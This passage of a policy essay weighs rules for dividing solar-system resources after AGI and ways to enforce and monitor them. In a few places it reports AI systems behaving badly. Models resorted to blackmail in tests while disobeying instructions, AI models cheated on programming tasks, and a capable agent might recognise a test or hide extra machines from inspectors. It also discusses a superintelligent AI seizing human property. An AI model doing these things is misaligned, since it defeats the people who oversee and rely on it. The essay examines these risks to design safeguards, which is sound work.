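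Under these proposals, everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the resources humanity can reach, and could sell it. A commenter on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) very roughly estimates each share as an Earth-sized piece of a Dyson swarm, a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy. The piece of the swarm would actually have about a quarter of the area that Earth presents to the Sun, and the Milky Way has about 30 stars per person.

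The case for letting people sell is that many have no use for a star thousands of years away. They could sell it to someone who cares more about the distant future and keep their share of sunlight. One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If the world's wealth is about $400 trillion, buyers who spent all of it could pay an average of $49,000 for each person's slice. This suggests that prices would be low, but people might sell anyway.

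In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of Russian industry. The vouchers were only part of the cause. Managers also acquired shares on favourable terms, and in 1995 the government let a few bankers take stakes in some of the most valuable companies in exchange for loans.

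Russians were also selling during an economic collapse, after prices had risen more than twentyfold in a year. In the Plan A scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, a citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People with that income would not have to sell a star to buy food, but they could still sell it for far too little, because nobody would know from experience what a star was worth.

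### Limits on selling, and the case for them

Critics of tradable shares object that trading would make today's wealth inequality permanent. After the first few mansions, another adds little to the owner's life, but someone who bought 1,000 shares of sunlight could run 1,000 times as much computing as someone with one share. If people could live as computer programs, that computing might let them live vastly longer. Tradable shares would also give people a reason to grab as much wealth as possible before AGI, and to fight safety rules that delayed their profits.

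A drafter could limit sales in several ways:

- **A waiting period** would give owners time to learn what their shares were worth. The *AI 2040* supplement considers one.
- **Release in stages** would limit what anyone could lose in one bad sale. The supplement suggests distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. This works only if people cannot sell later stages in advance.
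- **A ban on sales** would protect owners best, but it would also have to cover disguised sales, such as loans secured on a share or thousand-year leases. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits.
- **Short leases** would provide an income and return the share afterwards. They would have to be short compared with the doubling time, because a tenant whose industry doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years and might refuse to leave.

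The usual objection to a ban on selling shares is that it prevents trades both sides want and could leave resources idle. Owners could reduce that waste by lending their shares to projects they supported, such as a large space habitat. Short leases seem the best compromise for sunlight, since people would keep their shares and still earn something from them.

All these schemes depend on property rights surviving advanced AI, and *On Owning Galaxies* argues that assuming they will shows a lack of imagination. One reply accepts that their survival isn't obvious but argues that it is worth planning for. Companies are training AI to follow their specifications, not to redistribute all wealth, so existing property might well last.

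### A fixed split between great powers

Two governments could agree on percentages far more easily than 200 could. Forethought argues that even two systems would be better than one autocracy controlling everything, because people could compare them and the two could trade.

If the United States and China each took half the Sun's output and divided it equally among their citizens, each American would get about 12 times an equal global share, each Chinese citizen would get about three times that share, and the other six and a half billion people would get nothing. The two powers could reduce this inequality by reserving half of the total output for equal shares worldwide. Even that half would give each person about 1,200 times humanity's total present energy use.

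An enforceable split could also give a dictator a share that nobody could ever take away. If that share grew into colonies around other stars, the dictator's successors might rule far more people than have ever lived. Giving the shares to citizens would not solve this, because a government that controls its citizens can also control what they own.

Defenders of a split reply that without a deal, the dictator might win everything. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one defender points out that wars over religion used to be common, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most alternatives. The scenario bans slavery and torture, and the commenter suggests adding a right to leave. Another reader fears that believers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, so a dogmatic society might never change.

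A right to leave looks like the most useful of these protections, because it doesn't require everyone to agree on what counts as mistreatment. It would need outside inspectors and somewhere for people to go. Forethought also suggests giving deals an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources. An expiring right to sunlight is less dangerous than permanent sovereignty, though a dictator would still have the machines built with that sunlight after the right expired.

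### Auctioning permits

Governments already auction radio spectrum and offshore oil leases. They could also auction permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's output. Forethought mentions this option without recommending it. Auctions tend to give permits to companies that expect to use them well, and they raise public money.

The main objection to an auction is that the rich would win. An early auction might also raise very little. If buyers spent 1% of the world's wealth on the Sun's entire output, they would pay about $490 for each person's share. A later government might declare such a sale unfair and cancel it, and buyers who expected that would bid even less. Selling short-term permits in small batches would avoid most of this problem, because prices could rise as people learned what sunlight was worth. The proceeds could be divided equally among everyone.

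### Common ownership and rent

A public body could keep ownership of the resources, charge for their use, and pay the proceeds to people, much as Alaska pays residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

One scheme for sunlight combines common ownership with individual entitlements. Each person is entitled to about one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, and pays rent only on what their collectors catch beyond that. People list prices for their entitlements in a public register, and the state matches each operator who owes rent with the cheapest entitlement available. The operator then has 30 days to pay, which allows for slow communication across the solar system.

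Cheating would be fairly difficult because large collectors are hard to hide. But if owners could choose their tenants, an employer might hire only people who rented out their sunlight cheaply, so owners and tenants should be matched anonymously. The scheme would also need separate fees for shading Earth or other people's collectors, because someone who pays for sunlight can still harm others by blocking it.

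At first, a substantial charge might do more harm than good. A company that captured the first 1% of unused sunlight would deprive nobody and could make energy much cheaper, but a high rent might stop it from building. The matching system would keep early rents low by itself, because the owners of the 99% of entitlements still unrented would undercut one another until the price was close to zero.

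For the same reason, most people would earn almost nothing until sunlight became scarce. To pay people sooner, a drafter could set a fixed levy that began once collectors caught 0.1% of the Sun's output. If the collectors were 20% efficient, a levy of a tenth of their electricity would give each person about 5% of the energy that all of humanity uses now. Fixing the rate in advance would avoid the uncertainty that hurt the Moon Agreement.

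Guthmann proposes a much fuller form of common ownership. The state would take over all long-term capital just before superintelligence arrived, then hand control to an AI system required to give people good and roughly equal lives. Guthmann argues that this would work even if it were only 1% as efficient as capitalism. The arithmetic supports this, since 1% of one person's equal share of sunlight is about 25 times humanity's present energy use. But a commenter called the plan "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler", and Guthmann describes it as half-baked. A levy with a published formula would require much less trust.

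### Caps on any one holder

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* suggests capping what anyone in space may own below the amount needed to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Nobody knows what that amount is, and a cap would do little to prevent catastrophes that require few resources.

Inside the solar system, a cap on each contestant's share of resources could stop a head start from becoming permanent dominance. Suppose two contestants grow at the same rate, one starts a year early, and neither may take more than 5% of the Sun's output. The follower will reach the cap a year after the leader. It would have to survive that year, since the cap does not prevent the leader from attacking.

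The biggest weakness is that owners could evade the rule. One owner could set up 20 companies with 5% each, or give the machinery to 20 AI systems that cooperate, so inspectors would have to find out who could command the machines, which is much harder than counting collectors. Forethought also proposes laws to break up concentrations of power that arise from natural monopolies in space, but a government would have to enforce them while it was still stronger than the monopolist.

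### The one-eighth rule

In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose one-eighth because three more doublings would use up everything. They assumed that use would grow by about 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years, so people would have 60 years after reaching one-eighth to stop the growth before the material ran out.

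Self-replicating industry would make that warning far too short. If its use of material doubled every year, people would have three years of warning, and if it doubled every month, three months. To keep 60 years of warning with yearly doubling, they would have to stop after using about a billionth of a billionth of the material, which is roughly two tonnes of the asteroid belt.

The rule's effect also depends on which bodies are counted together. One-eighth of the combined mass of Mercury, the Moon and the asteroid belt is about 20 times the mass of the belt, so miners could use up the whole belt and still comply. Applying the limit separately to each planet, moon and group of asteroids would prevent that.

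If people leave seven-eighths untouched, later generations can still decide to use it, whereas nobody could restore an asteroid after mining it. This is the best reply to the objection that the rule wastes material that could support many more people. The usable eighth is also a great deal of material. In the asteroid belt, it would provide about a kilogram per square metre for a swarm covering 0.1% of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. But the rule does not settle who gets that eighth, so it needs to be combined with another rule.

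### Postponing the division

Rivals who cannot agree on how to divide the resources could postpone the decision. Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Other countries joined partly because the first terms were temporary.

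A temporary agreement on space resources could allow small projects but require many countries to approve large claims. The threshold might be a billionth of the Sun's output, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. The agreement's effect would depend heavily on what happened to a claim when countries could not agree. If the claim failed by default, a few countries could block it until someone paid them, whereas if it succeeded by default, the claimant could win just by stalling the negotiations.

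The United States seems unlikely to accept such a rule at present. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) quotes a White House proclamation of 3 November declaring the solar system "open to exploration, development, use" and permanent settlement by American citizens. The United States might prefer a rule that applies only beyond the solar system.

Forethought suggests a moratorium on interstellar travel until people know how to govern colonies around other stars, or until a set date such as 2100. Crossing the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years even near the speed of light, so waiting until 2100 would add less than a tenth of a percent to that time. The delay would give people time to learn what dangers colonists could create, which is why Forethought is open to extending it until technology has almost stopped improving.

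A moratorium that ends on a fixed date is easy to understand, but rivals could spend the intervening years preparing to launch on the first day. Ending it only after an agreement on who gets which stars would avoid that race, but anyone who disliked expansion could then block it indefinitely. Violations would also be hard to undo, because a fast probe that had left might be impossible to catch.

### Comparing and combining the rules

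These ratings are judgements. Fairness is how evenly a rule spreads resources among people, and reversibility is how easily a later generation could change the result.

| Rule | Fairness | Incentive to sign | Ease of checking | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, free to sell | High at first, then uncertain | Strong for most countries, weaker for leaders | Easy to count collectors, hard to trace owners | Low after sales |
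| Equal shares, short leases only | High | Much the same | Harder, because of disguised sales | Moderate |
| Great-power split | Low | Strong for the powers, weak for others | Fairly easy | Low unless it expires |
| Auctioned permits | Depends on who gets the money | Strong for rich countries | Easy | High if permits are short |
| Common ownership with rent | High | Better if charges start late | Easy for large collectors | High, since the rate can change |
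| Cap on each holder | Moderate | Strong for followers, weak for a leader | Hard to trace control | Moderate |
| One-eighth rule | Depends on who uses the eighth | Strong while the limit is far off | Easy for large bodies | High |
| Approval for large claims | Depends on the voting rule | Weak for leaders | Easy for large projects | High until approval |
| Interstellar moratorium | Treats everyone alike | Fairly strong, since waiting is cheap | Hard for very small probes | High unless someone launches |

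A drafter can combine several of these rules. For example, the United States and China could each take 20% of the Sun's output, everyone on Earth could share another 20% equally, and the remaining 40% could stay in reserve. Each person's equal share would be about 490 times all of humanity's present energy use. Short leases could keep a few people from acquiring most of those shares, and the two countries' portions could expire unless both countries renewed them.

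Giving the rest of the world a share would lose little support from cautious governments. In Forethought's example, if two powers would each get half the resources, both prefer a deal when their chances of winning are between 8% and 92%. Cutting each power's portion to 20% narrows that range only to about 17–83%, even though together they give up three-fifths of the resources. A government that valued every extra unit equally would reject the smaller portion if it had more than a 20% chance of winning, so a drafter needs to know which kind of government is negotiating before offering the rest of the world a share.

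## Making an agreement hold through an intelligence explosion

Two governments may prefer sharing the solar system to racing for it but still break their agreement once one pulls ahead. Whether the agreement lasts depends on when they sign it, how its terms account for growth, and what happens to a side that cheats.

### Signing early or waiting

The main reason to sign early is that a guaranteed share is most valuable as insurance while neither side knows who would win a race. Forethought also makes a fairness argument, drawing on the economist John Harsanyi, that people who choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it should pick rules that serve its members well on average. Once they know who is strong, the rules mostly reflect strength. This argument hardly applies to a country that already knows it has no chance of winning.

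The main reason to wait is that governments understand very little about what they would be dividing. Their values may change, and leaders might sign on the advice of AI systems that they neither understand nor fully trust. If machines did nearly all the work, a country that gave up its share of the sunlight for too little could not earn it back through labor.

Forethought suggests some safeguards for early deals between individuals, and states could use them too. The parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, found that it was badly conceived from the start. Cancelling a deal between states would still require the side that had benefited to give resources back. The parties could also cap the share of future resources that an early deal commits, for instance at 10%.

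Even with such a limit, an agreement can secure much of the benefit of an equal split. In Forethought's example, two cautious powers with even odds race for 10,000 units, and each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Suppose they agree to guarantee each other 500 units and let the winner take the other 9,000. By the same method, each would now value its position at about 2,200 units, compared with 5,000 under an equal split. The winner would also have less reason to cheat than under an equal split, because it would owe the loser only 5% of the total. A small guaranteed share therefore looks like the best thing to settle early, though it would not stop the race.

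### Permanent, expiring and conditional terms

Permanent terms offer the most certainty and do the most damage if they are wrong. Terms that expire are easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

A fixed expiry date works better when industry grows slowly. If industry in space doubled every year, it would be about a million times larger when a 20-year agreement expired. Forethought suggests that a law could instead lapse after a certain amount of computation. A space agreement could lapse after the total area of solar collectors had doubled three times. If that area doubled every month, negotiators would have only three months to replace the agreement, so this works only if the agreement also limits growth.

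"If-then" terms take effect when something measurable happens. Forethought's example is a rule that begins once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that considers rapid expansion very unlikely can sign such a rule and expect to give up almost nothing. But the threshold may be closer than it sounds, because today's space economy of more than $600 billion is already about 0.5% of world output. Much of that comes from satellite services and equipment sold on Earth, which are unrelated to asteroid mining.

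A physical threshold would be harder to dispute. One possibility is 1% of human energy use, or 190 gigawatts, which would require about 700 square kilometres of 20% efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun. Starmind's million satellites would reach this threshold if each produced 190 kilowatts, even though people would have built them on Earth. So the trigger should also require that machines in space make most of the hardware. After that, fewer than seven doublings would bring industry in space to humanity's present energy use. That could take less than seven months, so the parties would need to ratify the terms and train inspectors before the trigger.

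A drafter could combine these forms, with a small permanent share for each side, conditional limits on growth, and expiry dates for everything else.

### Four ways to enforce a deal between great powers

No court or army stands above the United States and China, so Forethought considers four ways they could enforce a deal themselves.

Under **balanced growth with retaliation**, both sides grow at the same pace, and each answers a small breach with a small penalty. This works only if each side can see the other's resources and weapons, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to comply. The Soviet-American SALT and START arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to let each side monitor the other's weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so each side remained vulnerable to retaliation.

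An agreement in space might require each side to leave its main power stations where the other could destroy them. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes a similar arrangement for data centres on Earth, which the parties could disable or destroy if the deal collapsed. Balanced growth fails if one side can secretly build what it needs to break away. Warning signs would include power use beyond what registered machines need, or a sudden effort to shield power stations that had been left exposed.

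Under **staged renegotiation**, the first deal covers only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and the parties negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Each side has to see what the other is stockpiling as well as using. But whoever is stronger at the next round can dictate terms, which removes most of the insurance. Both sides may also race beforehand to improve their positions. Factories or launchers far larger than the current allowance requires would be a sign of this. Shorter stages would help, because less power would shift between rounds.

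**AI systems bound to the terms.** *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Without such a constraint, an agent might break the treaty on its own initiative to help its government, and a rival could not tell whether the government had ordered it. AI agents are also less likely than officials to leak a violation or to fear prosecution. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. *Law-Following AI 3* applies the same reasoning to agreements on space made before AGI. A government will struggle to find partners if it cannot show that its agents will keep a deal.

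Forethought also proposes letting AI systems retaliate automatically, or damage their own side's assets if that side cheated. This would be a more proportionate version of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation after an attack. Each side would have to check what software the other's agents ran and confirm that no second set of agents operated outside the deal. Hackers could hijack the agents, and vague terms would leave loopholes. Some leading models have resorted to blackmail in tests, often while disobeying direct instructions. Inspectors could secretly test randomly chosen agents by ordering them to breach the treaty, though a capable agent might recognise the test.

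**A jointly built enforcer.** The two countries could create an AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter them both. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing in politics to capture, but Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The system would have to watch for industrial build-up and the creation of other superintelligent systems, among other things, as Forethought's proposal for AI guards on interstellar probes shows. Forethought would probably oppose those guards unless their designers could guarantee that they would enforce only a narrow code.

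An enforcer that did not grow would soon be too weak to enforce the treaty. If it started out the same size as each party and the parties doubled every year, each would be about 1,000 times its size after ten years. The treaty would therefore have to give the enforcer a fixed share of new production. Another danger is a design flaw shared by all the guards. Using many different designs reduces that risk, but Forethought notes that it also makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. On interstellar probes each guard acts alone, but guards around the Sun could vote, so that a majority could overrule a flawed one. If five designs each had an independent 1% chance of a wrong decision, at least three would be wrong together about once in 100,000 cases. Real designs would share training data and methods, so they would be wrong together more often than that. Both governments should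 keep copies of the software and compare them with the running versions, because an unexplained difference would be the clearest sign that the enforcer had been captured.

Governments have long experience with inspections and staged talks but none with AI enforcers. An early agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and staged talks while both sides tested AI enforcers where failure would be tolerable.

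### A monitoring plan for the solar system

Inspectors would mainly look for a side building up slowly from existing space assets until it reached a critical mass, one of the scenarios in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. No single check would reliably detect this.

| Part of the plan | What inspectors would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and payloads | Machinery for mining, refining and making chips | Ordinary equipment that its owner converts later |
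| Register of mines and collectors | Mass processed, collector area, who controls the machines, and the share of parts made in space | Machines that nobody registers |
| Heat survey | Bodies warmer than sunlight can explain | Small plants, or heat directed away from telescopes |
| Light survey | Reflections from collectors and dimming of the Sun | Thin collectors turned edge-on |
| Limits on self-replicating industry | Growth rates and supplies of essential parts | A hidden chip plant in space |

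Payload checks would fall mostly on the United States if Starship gives it around 99% of the world's launch capacity. At 145 flights a year, inspectors would have to clear one every two and a half days. American leaders would probably want something in return, such as access to Chinese robot factories. These checks are most useful early, because stopping launches would not remove self-replicating industry already in space.

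Heat is harder to hide than cargo, and a one-gigawatt plant in the middle of the asteroid belt would give off about seven times as much of it as a natural asteroid one kilometre across. Monitors could compare readings from infrared telescopes at several points around the Sun with the register. Measuring the Sun's brightness would give poor early warning. That brightness already varies by about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle, and an evenly spread swarm would have to be enormous to dim the Sun by that much.

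The agreement could limit self-replicating industry by requiring every new machine to use chips from supervised factories. Inspectors would then count chips instead of tracking every robot. This would stop working once someone could make adequate chips in space, so any chip plant off Earth should have inspectors from its first day. Forethought also suggests limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year, and Buteau describes auctioning permits for new robots and computing power.

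The plan could fail politically even if the instruments worked. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China is good at directing industry but badly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military-linked work, while the United States has the opposite weakness. One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership of AI companies. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's creators accept that China might attempt a covert project and that slow research on verification would make their plan riskier and more expensive.

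### How often inspectors must look

Suppose two sides have equal amounts of machinery and agree on a doubling time T. If one secretly doubles its machinery twice as fast, it will have 2^(t/T) times as much as the other after time t. Its share of the total rises from 50% to 55% after 0.29T. A 55% share is a reasonable limit for a cautious agreement, though any exact figure is arbitrary.

| Agreed doubling time | Time for a cheat growing twice as fast to reach a 55% share | Time for a hidden plant growing at the agreed rate to go from 1,000 to 100,000 tonnes |
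|---|---|---|
| Five years | 17 months | 33 years |
| One year | 3.5 months | 6.6 years |
| Six months | 7.5 weeks | 3.3 years |
| One month | 9 days | 6.6 months |

Inspectors have to detect the breach, confirm it and start a response within the time in the middle column. With yearly doubling, monthly inspections would leave about ten weeks to confirm the breach and start a response. With monthly doubling, inspectors could not reach a mine in the asteroid belt in time. They would need permanent instruments at every plant, and governments would have to authorise penalties in advance.

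The same calculation suggests that the agreed doubling time for industry in space should be at least three and a half times as long as detection and response take together. If diplomats need six months for both, industry in space should double no faster than every 21 months. Even in *AI 2040*, where governments deliberately slow AI down, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months. If industry in space grew at the same rate, governments would have about four and a half months to detect and respond to a breach there.

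### Whether ownership will mean anything to a superintelligent AI

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that property rights are entries in government databases, which last only while someone powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold even though the Aztecs owned it. A superintelligent AI could likewise take people's property, or persuade them to sign it away legally. Several AI systems might respect one another's property but not ours, much as people ignore the territory that dogs mark on trees. Even an AI that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve today's distribution of wealth.

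Lermen is attacking a view set out in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. On this view, if AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and today's shares of wealth persist. *Dos Capital* calls it odd to expect property rights to hold for whole galaxies when they are not fully secure on Earth.

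Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Lermen that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But if AI follows its developers' published rules, he argued, existing institutions could survive because nobody would have time to replace them. A chief executive who wanted to seize control would have to replace the safety staff with loyal and extremely competent people without anyone alerting the government. Critics answered that AI models still cheated on programming tasks, which suggested they had not absorbed the rules. One critic added that a whole company might turn on the rest of the world even if its chief executive could not do so alone.

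*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue. In its game-theoretic models, people and AI systems would, by default, each do best by disabling the other. Trade would give both a reason not to. That might work with systems of moderate power, but a system that could take everything would have little need to trade.

Lermen's objection is weaker against a treaty between powerful states than against a citizen's title to a star. If ownership lasts only while power supports it, two governments that can each punish the other can hold each other to an agreement, at least while they control their AI systems. Small countries and citizens with no such power are in a much worse position.

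### Whether AI will make early work pointless

Yarrow Bouchard raised another objection in the comments on *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025). If AGI arrives in ten years and makes progress ten times as fast, ten years of work on space governance would then take one year, so people who waited for AGI would finish in year 11 instead of year 10. If they could not trust AGI with the work, the problem would be its alignment or abilities, and they should work on that now.

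Jordan Stone replied that AI might be very good at building robots while governments ignored its advice. Stone added that some things would be hard to reverse by then, including who held launch sites and the lunar poles, which institutions existed, and where countries had placed their first space weapons. Bouchard answered that if AGI froze those things in place, it would freeze dictatorships and every other inequality too. Bouchard argued that people should concentrate on AGI itself because trying to perfect the world beforehand would be hopeless.

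Bouchard is probably right that much of the drafting can wait for advanced AI, which could compare lease terms or simulate orbits far better than a committee in 2027. But if industry doubled every month, a one-year lead could be decisive. After a year's delay, the leader would know it was winning, and better drafting would not make it willing to share. The other parties might no longer be able to get its signature or the right to inspect.

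### Steps open in 2027

80,000 Hours argues that delaying risky activity in space may require more international agreement than is achievable, and that settling rules in advance looks more promising. Several bodies could start work on those rules in 2027.

| Step | Who could take it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Add growth thresholds to the subjects for later UN talks | The UN working group on space resources | Any member can block it |
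| Put limits on very large satellite filings on the agenda for 2031 | Governments at the ITU's 2027 conference | Countries with large filings benefit from the present rules |
| Require launch customers to report collector area and parts made in space | The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches | Permissive American policy and commercial secrecy |
| Put expiry dates in new space laws | National legislatures | Companies want permanent rights |
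| Try mutual inspection of a few civilian payloads | The American and Chinese governments | Fear of revealing military technology |
| Work out how small a factory infrared surveys could detect | Astronomers and space agencies | Little money for a problem that seems remote |
| Test whether AI agents refuse orders that breach a treaty | AI companies and academic researchers | Vague treaty terms |

Forethought thinks governments neglect the subject because they consider very rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That disbelief could also make some rules easier to pass. For example, Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. It expects little resistance because hardly anyone plans to go.

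The research steps do not require rival governments to agree. Researchers are already working on AI agents that obey the law, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30 contributors. A useful first experiment would give agents control of a simulated asteroid mine, a limit on the mine's growth written in treaty language, and an order to exceed that limit. Researchers could then see whether the agents refused, looked for a loophole or hid the extra machines from a simulated inspector.
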